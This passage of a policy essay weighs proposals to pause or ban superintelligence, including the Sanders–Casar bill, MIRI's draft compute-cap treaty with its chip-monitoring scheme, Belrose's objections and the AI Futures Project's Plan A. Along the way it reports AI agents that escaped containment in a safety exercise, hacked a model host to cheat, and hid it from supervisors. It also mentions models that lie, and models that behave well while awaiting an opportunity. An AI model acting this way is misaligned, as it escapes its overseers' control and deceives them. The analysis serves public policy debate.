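The bill partly deals with this by acting earlier. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. On the first-try view, this is a sensible threshold because officials could look for these abilities in systems that are still too weak to take over. But o3 already lied often in 2025, so a strict reading of "deceive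 humans" would cover models that millions of people use. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which is milder than a ban. The law's reach would depend heavily on how the department interpreted this list.

The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations (FLOP), a measure of the computing used in training. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this threshold is slightly lower than the one in the 2023 letter. A fixed threshold would also allow more capable systems each year. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP system two years later with an eighth of the computing.

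A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would enforce all this. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The department would also monitor frontier systems for dangerous abilities, supervise the removal of those abilities, and work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

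Sanders and Casar also have the department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone builds anyway. This assumes people could still destroy it, and the first-try view gives no reason to expect that.

Fortune's "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'" (2026) reports that Sanders and Casar's proposal includes prison terms of up to 20 years in some cases, which they compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their summary also proposes a "corporate death penalty".

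The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, and Fortune thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump had told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Congress does not appear to have acted on the bill since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that also wants a deal between Trump and China's President Xi, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach.

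### The reasons behind the calls

Only Yudkowsky's call, among these, rests plainly on the view that alignment must work the first time. In TIME, he wrote that getting anything right on the "first really critical try" is an extraordinary thing to ask of science or engineering, and that if this try failed, humanity would not survive to learn from the mistake.

Signatories to the 2023 letter asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or replace humanity, and said that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. Someone could share all of these concerns and still expect alignment to be routine engineering. Reliable alignment would even make some of them more pressing, since an employer can replace more workers with an AI that does what it is told.

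Democratic consent matters even more in the 2025 Statement, which would not lift its prohibition on superintelligence without public support, even if the technology were proven safe. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay that quotes the Statement's introduction, adds a complaint about fairness. Its author might accept some risk for a technology that benefited everyone, but expects all of humanity to bear the risk while the benefits go mainly to the United States or China. Better alignment would lower that risk without changing who gets the benefits.

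Miotti's argument differs slightly from the first-try view because it rests on how far the research has got. He says no technical solution is in sight for controlling AI much smarter than people, and that capabilities are growing far faster than the research meant to control them. This would justify waiting even if failures were recoverable, though less urgently. In a second article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". People who trust iteration can partly agree, since they would rather learn from a laboratory failure than from a public disaster.

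Sanders makes almost every available argument for a ban. In his office's statement announcing the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he says that AI companies are losing control of their technology and that the public, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", must decide its future. His office also warns about AI-designed bioweapons, and complains that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised to stop if their models became too dangerous but have not taken meaningful steps to back up those promises.

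Sanders's main evidence is an incident that became public in July 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. His office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

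The iterative view depends on failures like this one, which people survive and can study. OpenAI could find out how the agents got out, fix the gap and test the repair. Sanders instead concludes that companies can't control the models they have and shouldn't build stronger ones. The two-week delay supports his view more than the escape does, because engineers can't correct a failure until they notice it, and a more capable system could do much more in two weeks. Still, an iterative response could require faster detection before the next model, without a permanent ban.

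### Belrose's case against a pause

Some people oppose a pause on safety grounds. In September 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make alignment harder. Engineers improve a complicated system by watching what it does, deciding what to change, and watching again. She wrote that if development paused at the level of GPT-4, researchers could repeat this process only on models that developers could already align fairly well, and would learn little about the faults of stronger ones.

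Belrose's historical evidence is the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, which she treats as an accidental pause. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose thinks very little of this helped with the language models that followed. She expects a pause to bring those conditions back, and plausible mistakes to become accepted wisdom because nobody could run the experiments that would expose them.

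Belrose also thinks AI developers have an unusually good feedback loop. They can read and change every number in a neural network, whereas parents can't see or edit a child's neurons. The standard training method calculates which small change to each number would most improve the model's score, makes those changes, and repeats until the score stops rising. In her view, a model could hardly hide a murder plot from this process, because the plot would do nothing to improve its answers and training would tend to replace it with something simpler.

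But training responds only to things that affect the score. A helpful model and a model that behaves well while it waits for a better opportunity might give the same answers and so get the same score. Belrose expects training to produce the simpler, honest model, but developers can't confirm this by looking at the numbers inside the model, which they can read but don't understand. Miotti quotes Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3% of what goes on inside an AI model.

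Events since 2023 give some support to both sides. Leike's team removed the blackmail problem by studying models much stronger than GPT-4, which a long pause would have kept them from building. Belrose had this kind of learning in mind. But GPT-4's good behaviour did not automatically carry over to the models of 2025, which lied and cheated until developers did more work on them. And in July 2026, OpenAI's agents were still willing to conceal what they were doing, whatever training they had received.

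Yudkowsky could accept all of this and still support a halt, because he doubts that the lessons carry over reliably to a system that could defeat everyone. If he is right, the lessons researchers would miss during a pause would not have protected them.

Belrose quotes Yudkowsky on the first critical try and agrees that people might get only one attempt if AI improved in a sudden leap, because the new system would outsmart everyone and every AI they trusted. She thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment comes from such leaps. But she expects gradual progress by default, partly because each further improvement takes much more computing power, and developers could then use each well-tested generation to help align the next. Yudkowsky thinks that even gradual progress eventually reaches a system that nobody can correct. In the worked example above, Belrose expects something close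 to the top row of the table, where every lesson transfers, and Yudkowsky expects something close to the bottom row.

Her objection also depends on when a pause begins and what it forbids. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4. A pause now would leave them with much more capable models, whose misbehaviour would give them plenty to study for a year or two. They would learn less if the rules stopped them from retraining those models. The Sanders bill sets its threshold below GPT-4, so a safety researcher would need to know whether "development" includes changing an existing model to study it.

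### Stockpiled chips

A pause on training doesn't stop chips from improving. Belrose assumes that computing performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. When the pause ended, developers could use all that added power at once and produce the sudden leap in AI capabilities she fears most.

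The length of the pause matters a great deal. At her rate, a six-month pause adds only about 15%, which is little reason to reject the 2023 letter. The 30-year pause Yudkowsky had in mind would add a factor of about 4,000.

Governments could respond to this objection by raising the legal limit on computing power in small steps when the pause ends. Belrose answers that the computing power used would still grow faster than without a pause, and she doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule. Governments could also restrict the production of advanced chips, but she thinks this would be much harder politically because the same chips have many ordinary uses. Yudkowsky's proposal to lower the limit over time answers the objection if governments can enforce it for decades. If enforcement collapsed after 30 years, AI capabilities would still jump suddenly, perhaps at the developer that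 had evaded the limit most successfully.

### Rivals who don't stop

Belrose doubts that every important country would join a pause, because each could gain so much by staying out or cheating. She expects the least careful researchers to move to countries outside the agreement, and illegal labs to rent computers there. Casar says people in the technology industry have similarly objected to his bill, opposing a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Trump makes the general point that "whoever wins superintelligence wins."

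Miotti replies that no country has an interest in building something that could overpower its own security forces. He also thinks governments could detect violations. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Satellites can find data centres that use as much power as a small city. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some governments might not believe in the danger and might go ahead regardless. They propose strict monitoring and enforcement, and cite the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as partial precedents.

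These replies work for a global ban whose inspectors can verify that everyone has stopped. They are much weaker as a defense of the Sanders bill, which would pause American companies at once and begin negotiations afterwards. Whether that is dangerous depends mostly on how large the American lead is and how careful the rivals are. Trump said in the same speech that the United States is ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, a short pause would be less risky than his talk of a race suggests, though a long one could use up the lead.

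As in the worked example, someone who is sure that nobody can align superintelligence would worry less about losing the race, but would also expect a pause in one country to achieve little, because the rival could still cause the catastrophe. Both views favour an international agreement, and a domestic pause is easier to defend if it helps bring one about.

### Bans without an end

Finally, Belrose thinks that any body enforcing a global pause would have to be so powerful that it would greatly increase the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe in itself. She would therefore oppose a global pause even if governments could achieve one.

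Miotti's plan is less centralised than the one she fears. Each country would ban superintelligence on its own territory, and governments would deal with outsiders through sanctions, export controls and other existing tools. He compares this to nuclear non-proliferation, which also looked hopeless at first, and points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

Nuclear non-proliferation is a weaker precedent for a ban on superintelligence than it seems. Several countries have built nuclear weapons since 1945, and the world has survived because nobody has used them. A ban on superintelligence would have to prevent anyone from building it. *The perpetual technological cage* adds that the first nuclear powers wrote the non-proliferation rules to restrict other countries while keeping their own weapons. A superintelligence ban would also have to bind the countries leading in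 AI.

A ban can also deprive people of a great deal if it covers too much. Casar stresses that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. A ban on superintelligence leaves most present uses alone, so the losses in the early years would be modest. They would grow if researchers learned how to build a safe superintelligence and the law still forbade it, so there is good reason to decide in advance what would end the ban.

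### When a stop should end

On the first-try view, a six-month pause is too short to be of much use by itself. Anyone who expects the missing science to take decades cannot expect a few months of writing safety rules to supply it. Someone who holds this view could still support the 2023 letter as a first step, because a pause would show that rival labs can stop together and would give governments time to prepare a longer one. The letter is compatible with this, since its signatories set no time limit on the moratorium they wanted governments to impose if the labs refused.

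The six-month pause makes more sense if alignment can be fixed by iteration, provided that developers are releasing models faster than they can fix them. It is doubtful that they were doing so in 2023, and Amodei later argued that pausing made little sense at that time. Someone who trusts iteration might prefer a conditional pause, in which a developer stops only if a model shows a dangerous ability specified in advance.

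Yudkowsky thinks people could eventually align a superintelligence, so his reasoning supports a halt that lasts until they know how, rather than an open-ended ban. MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would similarly stop dangerous work until AI development can proceed without risks such as human extinction. Somebody would still have to judge when that point had been reached, without being able to test the system by running it.

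The 2025 Statement has the same difficulty. Scientists who hold the iterative view could reach a consensus from a long record of success with weaker systems. Those who hold the first-try view would want a theory that could predict how a system will behave before anyone builds it. If the two groups never agreed on what counts as evidence, they would never reach a consensus, and the prohibition would be permanent in practice. The Statement also doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or which countries' publics have to approve.

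Miotti gives no condition, and his own argument makes this omission more serious. He warns that better algorithms and smaller chips might, within a few years, make superintelligence so cheap to build that nobody could monitor it, and he offers this as a reason to act quickly. But it also means that a ban might delay superintelligence only for a limited time. Since he sees no technical solution coming, he needs to explain what people should do with that time.

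Sanders's earlier proposals show how much the condition for ending a pause matters. A bill he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. This condition suits an argument from democratic consent, since elected representatives decide when the pause ends. It is a poor fit for the view that alignment must work the first time, because Congress can pass such a law long before anyone knows how to align a superintelligence.

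The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a similar weakness. It would end when the department had enough staff and clear rules, regardless of what researchers had learned by then. A government that disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one that favoured AI could end it early by writing lax rules. Under strict rules, the system would work roughly as the iterative view recommends, with a regulator examining each new model before allowing the next step.

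The permanent ban would then stop that process at the most important point. A company could earn approval for one model after another and collect years of safety evidence, but the department could not approve a superintelligence however good the evidence was. Congress could always repeal the law, which may be enough for people whose main concern is democratic control. Even some supporters seem to want a ban that isn't permanent. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Congress could add that qualification to the bill by listing the evidence that would require it to reconsider the ban.

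## The draft treaty to cap training compute

Most calls for a ban on superintelligence leave enforcement to later negotiators. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement that tries to work out enforcement in detail. Its fifteen articles cover how large a model people may train, where they may keep their chips, what they may research, and when one country may attack another's data centres. The team wants to delay superintelligence until people can build it safely, which it thinks could take decades.

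The United States and China would run the agreement as the first, and perhaps only, members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body under the council would set the detailed limits and track the chips. The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

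### The limits on training

Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Above that, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute needed, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models of any size, but could not train them further (known as post-training) with more than 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for things like medical systems, self-driving cars and safety tests.

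The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The pause in the Sanders bill would start at ten times the treaty's limit.

MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably tell what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. The draft treaty limits training compute instead, because a developer can estimate FLOP before training starts and an inspector can check the figure. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, and calls it a "gamble" to assume that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to build one. As a precaution, it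 sets the limit well below the compute used to train frontier models.

The draft treaty's caution makes sense if developers can't recognise the first critical try in advance. If alignment can be fixed by iteration, the limit has a serious drawback, because it rules out the models just above it, which developers would learn most from.

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty to cap training compute had the same upper limit and began regulation at 10²¹ FLOP. It was stricter in one respect, because countries would also have to ban the possession and use of systems above the cap, which would have outlawed GPT-4. Its enforcement was much weaker. Countries would report their own large stocks of chips and promise to negotiate an inspection agency later. Miotti expected better algorithms to make the cap too high over time, so he planned to lower it at reviews at least once a year. He did not propose restricting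 the research that produces those algorithms.

### Why chips are the point of control

AI chips are easier to track than software, which people can copy in seconds and hide anywhere. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Miotti points out that TSMC's factories in Taiwan are one bottleneck. Scher and colleagues add that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and that two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore count nearly every new AI chip, though China's growing domestic chip industry would add more sites. Taiwan, which China doesn't recognise as a state, could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

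The agreement measures chips against NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

The choice of 16 follows from the limits on training. Suppose each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves at half its top speed in a low-precision format. Sixteen chips then do 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and they reach 10²² FLOP after

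10²² / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 625,000 seconds,

or just over a week. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, nearly two years. Someone with an unregistered cluster could easily do a training run that should have had inspectors present, but would have to keep the machines going for two years to reach the size that nobody may train.

### Finding and watching the chips

Governments would start with the largest clusters, which are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. The target dates below come from the team's timetable.

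| Chips in the cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the very largest clusters, the target falls roughly when a cluster that started training on the first day would reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty text sets a stricter deadline than the timetable, giving countries 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, including the small ones that the team expects to take two years.

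Satellites can find the biggest sites by their size, waste heat and power lines. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. For clusters of around a thousand chips, governments would rely more on sales records and on interviews with the people who build and maintain data centres. To find clusters of fewer than a hundred chips, they would need whistleblowers, undercover purchases and payments to owners who come forward. Most small clusters would have to move to a monitored building, but their owners would keep the chips and could use them remotely.

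Smuggled chips are harder to deal with. The team thinks smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 is enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16 chips. MIRI admits that a cluster of that size "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

The next step is to track new chips from the factory to the registered facility where they will run. A factory that inspectors can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell chips to one another but would normally refuse to sell to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join.

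Finally, inspectors have to know what the registered chips are doing. Large-scale training would be illegal, but running a finished model (inference) would remain legal. With the algorithms of 2025, chips that are training a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that are only running one, so inspectors could connect them with slow cables that allow inference but not training. They could also measure power use, install cameras, and rerun a sample of the work an operator has declared to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

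Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring devices inside chips to take two to five more years to develop. Until then, verification would require foreign inspectors to enter some of each country's most sensitive buildings. The draft allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites, which would make the treaty easier to sign but leave gaps in verification at the sites where rivals most fear them.

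### What better algorithms do to the limits

All of these calculations ignore improvements in algorithms. The team uses an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and MIRI says more recent data suggest a much faster rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates, including one that the computing needed for the initial training of language models halves every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

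The table shows how these rates would affect the agreement if research continued. The middle column gives the time 16 unregistered chips would need, three years after the agreement begins, to match the result of a 10²⁴ FLOP run done on the agreement's first day. The last column shows when a developer could match that result with only 10²² FLOP, which is little enough that it would not have to tell anyone.

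| Gain in efficiency per year | Time needed by 16 chips after three years | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 3 days | 2.6 |
| Threefold | 27 days | 4.2 |
| Twofold | 3 months | 6.6 |
| 9% | 18 months | About 50 |

At the threefold rate, inspectors would also have to monitor ever smaller clusters to keep the same level of control. The limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, so by the fourth or fifth year the rules would have to cover ordinary home computers.

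A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not dangerous today. The amount of computing that a superintelligence needs matters more, but it is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 10²⁷ FLOP with current algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the requirement would fall to 10²⁴ in a little over six years and to 10²² in ten and a half. A halt meant to last for decades could not do so if the requirement fell that quickly.

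The bottom row of the table is based on evidence that small training runs have gained much less efficiency than large ones. One estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at almost 7,000-fold, with a factor of only about 2.6 independent of scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP may have become only about 20 times more efficient in a decade, which is less than hardware improved. The agreement's limits are far above 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the figure for a hidden cluster is probably between the extremes. If it is near the bottom of the range, small clusters are much less of a threat than the team fears.

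An average rate of progress can also hide sudden jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured progress to a single change, the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another change like that could make the treaty's limits unsafe with almost no warning.

### Restricting research

This is why the team would restrict research as well as training. Governments would ban or supervise work on better AI chips and work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also restrict methods for training one model across many scattered clusters. Without that rule, a hundred hidden groups of 16 chips might together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

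The team calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" and regrets having to propose it. It thinks enforcement is possible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. In monitored training runs, inspectors would check that developers used only techniques on an approved list, so a new algorithm would be evidence that someone had broken the rules. But the team accepts that governments could easily miss a few researchers working on an entirely different approach to AI, who might need only ordinary computers.

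The stronger objection is that a research ban may stop alignment work too. Much of that work consists of retraining models to see what changes, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully often also makes it more useful. The agreement partly addresses this by letting researchers use up to 10²³ FLOP to retrain an existing frontier model, with approval required above 10²². But they could not train the next generation of models to find out whether their methods still worked.

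The technical body would decide which research to ban, and the draft gives it only broad categories. A lenient official could allow research that makes the training limits useless, which would be the main worry for someone who thinks lessons from weaker models don't transfer. On the iterative view, a cautious official could do as much damage by stopping a great deal of the alignment work that would make superintelligence safe.

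### Inspections, force and withdrawal

A member that suspected a secret project could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval, and each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But the council would decide by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. An earlier version from September 2025, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have let a majority of a 15-member council approve inspections. The later draft is probably easier for the two countries to accept, but it would make cheating by either of them harder to investigate.

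Scher and colleagues rely instead on each power's own intelligence agencies. Members would promise not to hide from one another's satellites and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A country that vetoed an inspection would confirm its rival's suspicions, and the rival would then have to decide how to respond.

The draft covers enforcement in more detail than most treaties do. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could take "protective actions". It should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, but could then sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat was gone. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack.

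The team argues that leaders who understood the danger would act anyway, and that clear rules make both cheating and overreaction less likely. Its precedents include the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war. The promise not to retaliate would also be weakest when the two sides disagreed about the evidence. The council would review each attack afterwards, but a member that carried out an attack could block any finding against itself.

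A country could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to give up or destroy all its registered clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment, and other countries could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms are so harsh that a major power wanting to leave would probably stop complying instead of giving notice. A country that seized back a site with 100,000 H100s could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit, in about four months. Inspectors would notice at once, but other governments would have only those months to stop it by persuasion or force.

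Destroying all AI chips would provide more time, because a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its chip industry and data centres. The team decided against this because people would lose the benefits of the AI they already have.

### The costs and the rejected alternatives

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the world would give up useful AI capabilities and the United States would give up its lead. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets, companies and financial markets would lose money, and governments could misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They think the present course is more likely than their plan to end in authoritarian rule, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. That risk depends on someone managing to align it, which they doubt anyone is on course to do.

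The same doubt explains why the team rejects less drastic plans. Under a licensing system, a regulator would have to judge whether a superintelligence was safe, and the team says regulators don't know how to align one any better than companies do. A joint international project would remove the pressure to race, but it wouldn't know how to align one either. Racing ahead of rivals wouldn't help, since a misaligned superintelligence would threaten everyone, no matter who built it. People who trust iteration would object that a regulator or a joint project could learn from each model before allowing the next.

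The team also rejects waiting to pause until later. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once one exists, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as what they train. This matters most for AI that can do AI research, because copies running on legal chips could develop algorithms that make the training limits obsolete. In August 2025, the team thought existing models were probably not capable enough yet to make this a serious problem. Models have improved much since then, so an agreement signed now might need controls on inference from the start.

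The team also doubts plans like Leike's, in which AI would do much of the alignment research, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust. The team grants that such a plan might work but considers it an irresponsible gamble.

### Political will and a 10% risk

The MIRI team acknowledges that neither government is currently worried enough to sign. It suggests starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines, a promise not to use AI to attack power grids, and advance notice of large training runs. It adds that people often say a policy lacks political will until it suddenly has it. This shows that agreement is possible, but not that it is likely. Delay might also force negotiators to choose a lower limit. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would be as capable as one that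 takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today.

Governments could accept Scher and colleagues' case for a halt without being convinced that alignment must work the first time. The team argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, because industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against far smaller risks. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They add that a halt would help with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, so people could support it without worrying about misalignment.

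A 10% risk is enough to justify drastic action, but whether it justifies a halt lasting decades depends on what one counts besides individual deaths. Carlsmith calculates that eliminating a 10% risk is worth a delay of about 13 years if only individual deaths count, or a century if only the survival of civilisation does. A government would therefore have to care a good deal about future generations to accept a 30-year halt because of a 10% risk.

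Both figures assume the halt would remove the whole risk. If alignment improves through practice on successive models, a slower programme might reduce the 10% further than a halt, which would stop that practice.

### The halt and Plan A

The best-developed proposal for a slower programme comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends a way for the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As in MIRI's agreement, the two governments would declare their chips and pause training. They would then let AI become more capable in controlled steps and use the stronger models for alignment research.

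*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the scenario's two main objections to a complete and permanent pause: it would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and it could not stop every secret project. A comment under *Shut it down vs controlled takeoff*, a LessWrong post, adds to the first objection that an election, the death of a leader or a better way to hide data centres could end a halt before anyone had solved alignment. The world might then rush through the remaining steps and face about as much risk as before.

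The post itself is more favourable to a halt. It argues that the hardest political step is getting rival powers to gather their chips where their rivals can inspect them, and that both plans need this. After that, a rule that everyone must stop is simpler than one that requires officials to separate safe training runs from unsafe ones, year after year, while companies lobby them. A halt would also free researchers from the pressure to decide that a model is safe because a competitor is about to release one.

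Plan A could also lead to a sudden burst of AI progress if the deal collapsed. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the research organisation Forethought points out that the world's stock of computing power would grow about a hundredfold in the deal's first three years. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times faster. If the deal collapsed after three years, that progress would therefore be about 25 times faster than if nobody had paused, and a year's developments might take two weeks. Forethought leans toward limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly. MIRI's agreement would restrict both and let the council cap chip production, so AI capabilities would jump less if it collapsed.

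Plan A would let each side destroy the other's data centres by putting American ones in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that a government would do this, since it would lose its own data centres in return and might fall further behind a rival that had already copied its best models elsewhere. Much the same doubt applies to MIRI's protective actions. Both plans depend on leaders remaining convinced, perhaps through several changes of government, that preventing anyone from winning the race matters more than winning it themselves.

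The choice between the plans depends mainly on whether people can get useful alignment research out of models stronger than today's but still controllable. If they can, a halt gives up the best tool for solving alignment, and the halt may end before anyone has solved it by other means. Supporters of a halt expect any AI that can do the hardest parts of the research to be too dangerous to trust with them. If they are right, people would spend Plan A's ten years approaching the critical try with AI help they can't rely on.

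### What could lift the halt

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the halt. Alignment research should be a strong field with years of success and an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence. There should also be controls against misuse and a single, cautious project that is monitored globally.

The first condition fits the iterative view much better than the view that led the team to propose a halt. As in the worked example above, a council that looked only at past success with weaker systems could not tell a 5% risk from a 50% one.

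The council would need evidence about whether findings from small models hold for larger ones, and researchers could collect some of this during a halt. They could develop a theory on small models and use it to predict how the largest existing models will behave in situations nobody has tried. Those models took more than a thousand times as much computing as the 10²² FLOP anyone may use freely. If the predictions kept coming true over a range that wide, the council would have good reason to think the theory extended somewhat further. Researchers could also look for ways to read a model's aims from its internal numbers, and test them on models that other people had secretly trained to have bad aims.

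Neither kind of evidence would be conclusive, because none of the models tested could take power from humans, and Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only in models that could. Someone would eventually have to rely on a theory beyond the range where it had been tested, as NASA did with each new probe. The halt could make that step smaller and better understood, but the halt would never end if the council insisted on direct proof. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on people with enhanced intelligence, who might find a better theory but would still have to trust it before the decisive test.

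Miotti tried to solve the problem in a 2023 draft treaty by having its agency study highly powerful AI. The agency could lift the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely. Studying these systems would produce more relevant evidence, but the agency would have to work with the systems the treaty was meant to keep anyone from building.

Some supporters of Plan A complain that MIRI's agreement has no proper exit from the halt. Its defenders reply that future officials will know more and can judge each safety case as it arrives, and that Plan A is hardly more specific. The second point seems right. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor computing but not how they would make decisions. MIRI's draft does specify who decides. The council would hold a review every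 three years and could relax the limits only by consensus. If only one of the United States and China became convinced that alignment was solved, the halt would continue until the other was convinced too or the first broke the agreement.

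## If-then commitments

A company that refuses to halt AI development now can still promise to stop later if a specific danger appears. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with the evaluation group METR in 2023, explains these "if-then commitments" in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Each has four parts: a capability threshold (the level of a dangerous ability that triggers the promise), a test that shows whether a model is near it, a safeguard that must then be in place, and a commitment to stop if the safeguard isn't ready.

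Karnofsky's main argument is that people can accept an if-then commitment without agreeing on how close the danger is. Someone who expects dangerous models next year expects the commitment to produce strong safeguards then, while someone who thinks such models are decades away expects it to require little more than some testing. The commitment also gives a company's security and safety teams something definite to prepare for.

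### Help with a biological weapon

Karnofsky's detailed example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to use it to kill. If a model with the same knowledge were widely available, anyone could get expert advice from it.

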